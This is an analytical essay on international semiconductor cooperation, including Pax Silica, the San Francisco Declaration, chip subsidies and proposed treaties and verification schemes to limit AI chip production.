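TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020. It delayed the start of production because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, then began making 4-nanometre chips in large numbers at the end of 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. That is a success for American policy, since no factory in the country had made such chips before, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

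The subsidy's effect is harder to determine. TSMC raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, without a new grant, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on foreign chips. Its biggest customers, which are American, also wanted a second source. The grant probably helped start the project, but it cannot be credited with the whole $165 billion.

TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in February 2024, less than two years after construction began, with up to ¥476 billion from the Japanese government. It makes older and simpler chips for cars and cameras, so comparing its construction time with that of a more advanced plant slightly overstates Japan's speed. India pays up to half the cost of a chip plant. Its largest project, by Tata and Taiwan's Powerchip, is for chips at 28 nanometres and above, and like the Kumamoto plant, it will not make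 AI accelerators.

Europe's results are weaker. The EU's Chips Act aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that Europe was very unlikely to meet that target. The European Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent. The auditors noted that the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion, about 5 per cent of the €86 billion in public and private money the law was supposed to attract. By comparison, the world's leading chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment from 2020 to 2023.

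*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, blames competition between European governments, each of which wants factories and laboratories on its own territory. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a plant that Intel cancelled in 2025. Germany had not paid out the subsidy, so it lost time but little money.

Europe's 20 per cent target was not a good measure of security. Europe's output could double while its share stayed the same, if the rest of the world's output also doubled. Europe could also make a fifth of all chips and still produce no accelerators, if its factories made chips for cars.

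China has had failures too. Local officials in Wuhan backed HSMC, a company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced factories but collapsed without producing a commercial chip. A government can absorb a few such losses if other companies succeed, as SMIC and CXMT have. But outsiders can't tell from the announced totals how much money went into working factories.

### The Trade and Technology Council and Chip 4

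In December 2022 the EU and the United States agreed to tell each other what public support they gave to chip companies and to warn each other about possible shortages. They made both arrangements through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers set up in 2021. In April 2024 the ministers extended both for three years and said the early-warning arrangement had already helped them monitor the gallium and germanium markets.

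Exchanging information did not stop governments from bidding. In June 2023, six months after the first arrangement, Germany raised its offer to Intel from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion, though Intel's planned investment had also grown. Knowing a rival's offer can help a government decide how much more to pay. The information would be more useful if the two sides had also agreed to limit subsidies, for example to a maximum share of a factory's cost, but they never did. The ministers' meetings lapsed after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

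In 2022, the United States also proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that journalists called "Chip 4". The membership was almost ideal, since companies from these four places design, manufacture and package nearly all the world's best accelerators. Senior officials met by video in February 2023 and discussed early warnings of shortages, but published no agreement. South Korea was reluctant because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 per cent of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK hynix had factories in China that Beijing could have punished.

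### The G7 and OECD groups

The G7 countries set up a contact group on semiconductors in 2024 so that the responsible officials could share information and know whom to call in a crisis. The OECD had started an informal network of governments the year before. The network's most useful product is probably a common way of classifying chips and factories.

Governments can't spot a shortage together unless they measure chip production capacity the same way. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so a country that reports 100,000 of the smaller wafers a month has less capacity than one that reports 50,000 of the larger ones, even if both use the same process. The shared classification also separates types of chip, because spare capacity for power chips doesn't help a company that needs DRAM.

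None of these groups has a rule for sharing scarce supplies, but the EU has one for its own territory. In a declared crisis, the Commission can order certain subsidised factories covered by the law to fill priority orders before their other contracts. This power doesn't help when no European factory makes the chip that is needed, and the EU did not use it when carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips in 2025. Still, it gives taxpayers a claim on the output of factories they helped pay for, which none of the international groups offers.

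### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, the most ambitious of these efforts, in December 2025. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they want to deepen their economic partnership across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They also say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology from outsiders and build trusted data networks. They promise to "endeavor to provide access" to the latest technology for trusted partners.

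The text relies almost entirely on verbs such as "affirm", "recognise", "believe" and "seek". The signatories agree that they need to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, but accept no limits on their own subsidies. The text has no budget, deadline or explanation of what "trusted partners" can expect in a shortage.

The Pax Silica text is easy to sign. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more, including the Netherlands, Germany, Chile, Kazakhstan and the EU itself, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). By August there were 25. This count is easily confused with the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity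 Statement, a separate 2026 document about promoting AI.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a way to improve coordination and create opportunities for European companies. The Commission signed shortly after proposing a second Chips Act, which suggests that it sees Pax Silica as a supplement to its own industrial policy.

Taiwan takes part but has not signed the declaration, and instead endorsed its principles in a joint statement with the United States. Most signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so this arrangement probably lets it attend without drawing them into a dispute with China. It also gives Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages most accelerators, a weaker formal position than Costa Rica.

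### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven countries that had signed at the launch, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to the State Department's account in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the new text turns shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

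The common baseline is a description of what the signatories want to protect. One category is sensitive technology, including materials, components, manufacturing equipment and know-how that could give a hostile country a military advantage or economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

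- rules that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI technology

If ten governments agree that a certain etching tool is sensitive, they may find it easier to write matching export rules for it. But each government still applies its own law, and the signatories face no deadline or penalty like those in the MATCH Act.

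The absent countries matter more than the number of signatories. Japan and South Korea were among the first ten to sign, but the Netherlands (home of ASML), Germany (home of Zeiss and TRUMPF) and Taiwan were not. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. Without the Dutch, a working group on chip supply would lack the government that licenses exports of the most important chipmaking machines.

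### Announced money and real money

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and would work with Congress to find the money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The full amount would cover only about a day and a half of TSMC's capital spending for 2026.

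In August the department invited bids for a system to check and speed up cargo passing through Panama, with a ceiling of $50 million for a single award. Bidders had eight days to respond. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner.

The biggest investment figure is for an industrial hub that the Philippines plans to build at New Clark City, north of Manila. *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) gives the Philippine government's estimate of up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs. Officials hope companies will spend this money, but no government has promised to pay it.

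Private investors and sovereign wealth funds could still make the initiative much larger than its public budget. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) reports that at least three members have made funding commitments through such funds. But a fund that expects a profit will choose profitable projects, and stockpiles or spare production lines that stand idle in normal years usually aren't profitable.

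| Agreement | Binding duties | Shared data | Joint money | Rule for scarce supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and Technology Council | No | Yes, on subsidies and shortages | No | No |
| Chip 4 | No | Discussed | No | No |
| G7 and OECD groups | No | Yes, informally | No | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration | No | A general aim | Announced, but no confirmed public spending | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | No known enforcement | Possibly, through working groups | None known | None known |

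Data sharing is the only test that any of these agreements clearly passes. It costs little and doesn't threaten any government's control of its own industry. But governments can share only what they know, and companies rarely tell them how much inventory they hold.

### Arguments for Pax Silica

Supporters say a loose coalition suits a supply chain that no country can control alone. Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, calls this idea "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). On this view, a country gains more independence by relying on several friendly partners than by trying to make everything itself. The evidence on self-sufficiency supports this view, at least for advanced chips.

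The Atlantic Council sees other advantages over earlier American efforts. Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres together, and it chooses members for what they can contribute. The Biden administration's licensing system for AI chips had put India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in a second tier, which they resented. All three are now full members. The initiative also grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories in about eight months. A treaty with binding duties would probably have taken years and attracted fewer countries.

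But companies from Pax Silica's member countries may not be able to sell into the system their governments are joining. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia in the main American programme for exporting AI technology. It wants Pax Silica to pay for mineral processing in mining countries and to let skilled workers move between members. A training programme with Stanford University, announced in June, is a small step towards the second aim.

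### Criticism from China and Europe

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed circles along ideological lines, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make Western companies lose customers.

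The point about costs is fair, because smaller markets do make research more expensive per chip. But it is less persuasive because China restricted gallium, germanium and rare earths, which gave other countries an obvious reason to look for new suppliers. The San Francisco Declaration doesn't name China, but most readers will assume it refers to China.

Before the EU signed Pax Silica, the Elcano Royal Institute argued that it created no new policy and mostly advertised what the United States was already doing. The institute also saw a hierarchy forming, in which allies would get priority in a crisis and everyone else would remain customers on American terms. It thought the United States preferred to deal with European countries one at a time because a divided Europe is easier to manage.

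Part of the institute's analysis is now out of date. It attributed India's absence from the founding group to a lack of cutting-edge chip technology, but India has since joined, as have Argentina and El Salvador. The initiative no longer looks limited to countries at the technological frontier. The EU itself has also signed, although Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed separately at the same summit, which fits the institute's point about one-at-a-time diplomacy. It is plausible that allies would get priority in a crisis, but that would depend on American decisions at the time, because the members never put it in writing. An ally that gave up Chinese business in the hope of priority would be taking a considerable risk.

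### Objections in the Philippines

The strongest public opposition has come from the Philippines, which joined in April 2026. The country already assembles and tests many chips, and its government wants the New Clark City hub to bring in more valuable work. Le reports that the 4,000-acre site would use up to 3 gigawatts of electricity and 65 to 90 million litres of water a day, which is as much water as 600,000 households use. The state agency in charge says it will treat and recycle surplus water from local waterways. It has awarded a contract for 500 megawatts of solar power, which would cover a sixth of the site's maximum demand in full sun.

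The land is also in dispute. The agency says the site is public, foreign investors can only lease it, and the project will not displace Indigenous people. Members of the Aeta community say the agency is already pressing them to leave, and some have a pending claim to the area as ancestral land. A Philippine environmental group argues in *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) that checking each factory separately would miss the combined effect of mines, power plants, chip factories and data centres. The group expects foreign companies to take most of the profit.

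Thousands protested when President Trump visited in November. Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests around the protests, including arrests of journalists (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). President Marcos defended the project and stressed that he had signed no deal for it (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US*). His officials still hoped to agree on a framework by the end of the year.

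Smith accepts that the Philippines has good reasons to want American investment, including Chinese pressure in the South China Sea. He asks what Filipino suppliers could do after a foreign investor left, which is a better test of the hub than the number of jobs promised. The protesters' network has asked the government to publish the draft agreement. Local people could then check whether it includes the promises about land and water, and whether those promises are binding.

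## What forms could closer integration take, and should it speed AI hardware up?

Under closer integration, countries would give up some freedom over chip research, supply or sales in return for binding promises from others. Allies could do this through a research consortium, an agreement on who makes what, or a laboratory under a treaty, and some narrower kinds of cooperation could include China. Some researchers would use the same supply chain to limit AI chips rather than to increase computing power.

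### A consortium of allies

The easiest design would connect pilot lines that already exist or are under construction, such as those in Belgium, Japan and New York state. A photoresist maker that joined in one country could test its material in the others. Each government would pay for the buildings and machines on its own territory, companies would pay fees, and a common fund would cover work that needs several sites. Imec's ownership rules could apply at every site, so companies would license results from the programmes they had paid for.

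A company could leave at the end of a programme and keep its licences. Governments should have to give several years' notice before leaving, because nobody will plan experiments around a line that may close next year. Members would most likely cheat by sending weak engineers and keeping their best ideas at home. Reviewers from the other members could check each company's results and refuse to renew the membership of any that produced none.

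Moving wafers between sites would cause delays. Traces of metal from one factory can contaminate the machines in another, so each factory would have to test incoming wafers and might reject some. Export rules could cause longer delays if every exchange of data needed its own licence. Members could avoid most of the licensing delay by issuing one licence for a whole programme.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a related proposal by the researcher Belfield for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. Attaching a chip consortium to that partnership would probably bring in more money. It would also make the consortium an instrument of American policy, without the neutrality that helps imec.

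Smaller economies might get little from either arrangement. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 where experts from universities, companies and government discussed this. The participants wanted "strategic interdependence", a balance between local resilience and global cooperation, along with public money for open-source hardware, but the workshop didn't test these ideas. A consortium could help by letting universities in countries without chip factories put their designs on shared test wafers, which is fairly cheap because dozens of designs fit on one wafer.

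### Specialisation with guaranteed supply

Countries could also agree to stop duplicating one another's factories. South Korea would concentrate on memory, Japan on materials and the Netherlands on lithography, roughly as they do now. Each would limit subsidies for plants that compete with a partner's, and in return the partner would promise to keep supplying it during a shortage.

That promise needs an exact rule. Suppose one country's memory makers normally sell 60 units at home and 40 to partners, and a fire cuts their output to 70. If home customers come first, they get 60 and the partners get 10. Under a proportional rule, everyone gets 70 per cent of their normal amount, so home customers get 42 and the partners get 28.

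The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an Arab oil embargo, is the closest precedent. Its members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and its founding agreement sets a formula for sharing oil in an emergency. Chips are harder to share than oil because memory that has passed the tests for one accelerator may not work in another.

A case from 2026 shows why allies might want such promises in writing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department required the American AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts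 gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access and capacity shared by several countries in a region. Their case concerns AI models, but a chip buyer would be in a similar position, except that it could keep using the chips it had already installed.

Each country would pay for its own industry, and all would share the cost of stockpiles and spare production lines. Companies would keep their own technology. The notice period for leaving should be at least as long as the remaining partners would need to replace the departing country's production, which might be five years for a memory factory and much longer for EUV lithography. Ratification could take years, and competition authorities would have to let companies pool order data.

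Customs records and audits of order books would show whether a supplier had favoured its home customers. But a government could blame technical problems at a factory, or let rising prices push foreign buyers out, and auditors might need months to prove otherwise. Governments also gain most from breaking the promise when the shortage is worst. Members could deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they cheated, but no plausible deposit would matter much to a country at war. Keeping some duplicate capacity would be sensible, even though it gives up part of the saving from specialisation.

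### A laboratory under a treaty

People who want governments to develop AI jointly often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider. The other common model is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, whose record is very different from CERN's.

| | Large Hadron Collider | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | CERN's member states, roughly in proportion to national income, with help from other countries | EU about 45 per cent; China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9 per cent each |
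| Early budget | 2.6 billion Swiss francs | About €5 billion |
| Later cost | Overrun of 480 million francs, according to a 2001 review | More than €20 billion, with another €5 billion proposed in 2024 |
| Planned start | 2005 | 2016 |
| Actual or expected start | 2008, followed by a year of repairs | 2034, and 2039 with the intended fuel |

The collider ran about 18 per cent over budget, while ITER's cost has at least quadrupled. ITER's total is approximate because its members mostly contribute equipment and don't all price it the same way.

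Part of the difference comes from the science, since CERN had built several accelerators before and nobody had built a fusion reactor of ITER's size. How the projects were organised also mattered. CERN collects money from its members and buys most of what it needs for its accelerators, while ITER's members make most of the parts themselves because each wants its own companies to learn how. For example, Europe and South Korea both built sections of the steel vessel that will surround the hot fuel. Some of the edges did not match closely enough to weld, and the repairs contributed to the latest delay.

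A treaty laboratory for chips should therefore collect money from its members instead of parts. Even then it would suit only research that companies don't expect to use for 15 years or so, such as transistors made from new materials. Chipmakers introduce a new node every two or three years, so a delay as long as ITER's would last at least six generations. The treaty could also take a long time to negotiate. The American and Soviet leaders proposed the project that became ITER in 1985, but the members didn't sign the final agreement until 2006.

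CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results and forbids military work. Chipmakers would be unlikely to share their best ideas with a laboratory under those rules. ITER's rules are a better model because its members license inventions to one another on equal terms.

Members can leave CERN fairly easily, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. But ITER members other than the EU, which hosts the reactor, can leave only after ten years and still owe their share of the construction cost. Missed payments are easy to see, but the other members can do little about them. When the US Congress cut almost all of the American payment to ITER for 2008, the project had to continue without the money.

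### Three partners, one machine

Suppose three countries want to build a lithography machine that uses light of 6.7 nanometres, about half the wavelength of EUV. By ASML's formula, it could print features half as large with the same aperture. One partner supplies the mirrors, one the light source and one a test factory. Each could hold up the other two:

- The optics partner could send its best mirrors to another customer, or its government could refuse an export licence.
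- The source partner could switch to a different material for making the light. That might shift the wavelength, and the mirrors reflect well only within a very narrow range.
- The factory partner could keep its test data to itself, so the others couldn't find out why the machine printed badly.

Suppose also that each partner has to spend €3 billion, and that the finished machine will earn €12 billion, which they have agreed to split equally. Each expects to receive €4 billion and make a profit of €1 billion. The mirrors and light source have to be built first. Once the other two partners have paid for them, the factory partner refuses to start without a better deal.

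The mirrors and the source are worth nothing without the factory, so their owners will accept a bad deal rather than no deal. Suppose the three bargain again and split equally whatever they can still gain. That is €12 billion minus the €3 billion that the factory partner has yet to spend, or €3 billion each. The first two only get their money back, and the factory partner takes the entire profit of €3 billion. In general, if the partners bargain in this way, each one's profit in billions of euros is

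profit = 1 + average amount spent so far − own amount spent so far

A partner that foresees this won't want to go first, and the programme may never begin.

The partners could reduce the risk by dividing the work into six stages of €0.5 billion each, with nobody starting a stage until all three have finished the one before. A partner that stalls is then at most one stage behind. Stalling can raise its profit from €1 billion to €1.33 billion, while the others still make €0.83 billion each. Requiring each partner to put down a deposit of slightly more than €0.33 billion, which it loses if it stalls, would remove the incentive to do so. Without stages, the deposit would have to exceed €2 billion.

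Independent engineers would have to decide whether a late partner was stalling or had real technical trouble, since honest delays are likely. If each of three partners has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, all three finish on time in only about half of cases (0.8³ = 0.51).

Other terms would also help. The contract could fix the wavelength and the acceptance tests at the start, and governments could grant export licences for the programme's full length. The contract could also require a partner that leaves to license its designs to the others and let them hire a replacement. Each partner could own a stake in the others' businesses, as ASML does in Zeiss's chip-optics business, so that it would lose money by harming them.

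These terms have limits, because technical drawings don't teach anyone how to polish a mirror, and a government can override a contract on security grounds. A second light source from another country would protect better against losing the first, but it would cost €3 billion and use up the whole expected profit. ASML dealt with this problem by buying Cymer, the company that made its light sources, but governments can't buy one another.

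### Cooperation that includes China

Cooperation between China and the American allies would have to avoid anything that either side regards as an important advantage. That leaves technical standards, the safety of factory chemicals, some basic materials science and warnings about accidents. Each government would pay for its own people, the results would be public, and either side could leave at any time. JEDEC, the body that sets standards for computer memory, already has Chinese and American members.

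When everyone publishes their research, there is little to steal, but a country could still hide an accident. Visas and sanctions lists could delay joint work for months. A political crisis might end it, although past experience is mixed. Russia shipped a large magnet to ITER in late 2022, months after invading Ukraine, but CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024.

A warning system for hardware could cover factory fires, contaminated chemicals and sudden halts in exports. If an accident at a Chinese refinery stopped shipments of gallium, an early call might keep US officials from mistaking the stoppage for an embargo. They could roughly check the explanation against customs data and satellite images.

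In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a warning channel for AI incidents. They had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to restart talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They signed nothing on AI at that summit, and the chips that Washington had licensed for China had still not shipped in September, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

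At the White House that month, the two governments created both the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions chips. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

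Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

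Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting described hardware as a point of dispute. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the restrictions remained unresolved. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that China had ordered few of them. The two countries have a separate process for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, but it covers only "non-strategic" imports such as farm products and consumer goods.

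None of the talks' announced results included joint chip research, shared production or monitoring of AI chips. The talks could still lead to hardware cooperation later, since any inspection scheme would need officials who already knew one another. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Washington therefore has a good reason to keep talking, and Beijing has a reason to reveal very little.

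### A treaty to limit AI chips

Most supporters of closer integration want computing power to become cheaper and more plentiful. Shared research and fewer shortages should help, and universities and poorer countries would probably benefit most, because they can't outbid large AI companies for scarce chips. But cheaper computing has drawbacks too. Participants in Arnez-Jordan and colleagues' workshop worried about a "rebound effect", in which people use so much more AI that they cancel out efficiency gains. If a new chip halves the energy per calculation and people do three times as many calculations, energy use rises by half.

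A more fundamental objection is that faster hardware may be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argues that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty to prevent it from being built too soon (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

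The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that many. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, countries would have to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored clusters could do little prohibited training.

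Several provisions concern the supply chain:

- Inspectors would follow AI chips from the manufacture of memory and logic through packaging, testing and assembly. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but every sale of equipment for making them would need American and Chinese consent. A country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave.
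- Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment.
- The United States and China could cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that replaced old ones and allowed modest growth.
- The treaty would restrict research on better ways to make AI chips and on faster or more efficient designs. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban.

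A production cap could be severe. Suppose the world had AI chips equal to 50 million H100s, each chip lasted five years, and the treaty let the total grow by 5 per cent a year. The cap would then be 12.5 million H100 equivalents a year, about half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026.

The research restrictions would cover much of an allied consortium's work, and certainly a new lithography machine for AI chips. Scher and colleagues want them because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could also let someone make chips outside the monitored supply chain.

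The United States and China would fund the organisation and be the only initial members of its executive council, each with a veto. Others could join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### How inspectors would check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while a developer may be able to spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if countries let them in.

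Chips might later be able to prove their location by answering signals from several servers. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make a different device answer in its place. Another method is to slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

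Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms of this kind and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Electricity meters and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts calculations inside a chip. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across an H100, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Stopping a government with a good laboratory from disabling them is much harder than finding room for them. Ansari thinks a treaty could rely instead on devices that show when someone has tampered with them, as nuclear inspectors do.

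Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to install enough of them, so enough might be in place in five and a half to eight years. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated and harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design, a separate secure processor that they thought engineers could test within two years and add to existing chips. But a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in controls. For now, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres.

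### Objections and replies

The draft's own commentary contains some of the strongest doubts about feasibility. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Better software is another problem. They cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of AI ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁴ calculations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, close to the lower threshold.

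Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would also restrict research on AI methods. Governments would have to keep track of the people able to do this research, including roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. They also assumed in 2025 that existing AI models couldn't contribute much to building more dangerous ones. AI now does a larger share of the leading laboratories' research, so inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do as well as look for new training runs.

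Neither government has shown any wish to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency, which the 2026 talks might eventually provide. They also think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

A second serious drawback is the loss of benefits from AI. The draft answers part of this objection by letting people keep using existing AI models and allowing exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also hope that the restrictions on research would do negligible damage outside AI, but this seems too optimistic for chipmaking. Phone and PC chips are made with the same advanced processes as AI accelerators, so it would be very hard to stop progress in making AI chips without slowing progress in making the others.

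The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments could block sales of chipmaking equipment to any country, and the draft mentions technology that would let their council switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, ten people or fewer might hold that power. They add that narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse. The American and Chinese vetoes would let each government restrain the other, but they wouldn't protect a smaller country from a decision both supported.

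These replies depend heavily on how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who accepts that figure could still oppose the treaty if they expected secret projects to continue, because it would then slow the countries that complied but reduce the danger much less. People who think the risk is tiny have little reason to accept any limit on chips.

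Undecided governments could start with a shared register of large AI chip sales. It would help them divide supplies in a shortage and catch smugglers, and a later treaty could build on it. It would be easier to set up while the supply chain is still narrow. But it would also show each government which foreign customers it could cut off, so members would need to agree in advance on who could see the data and how they could use it.
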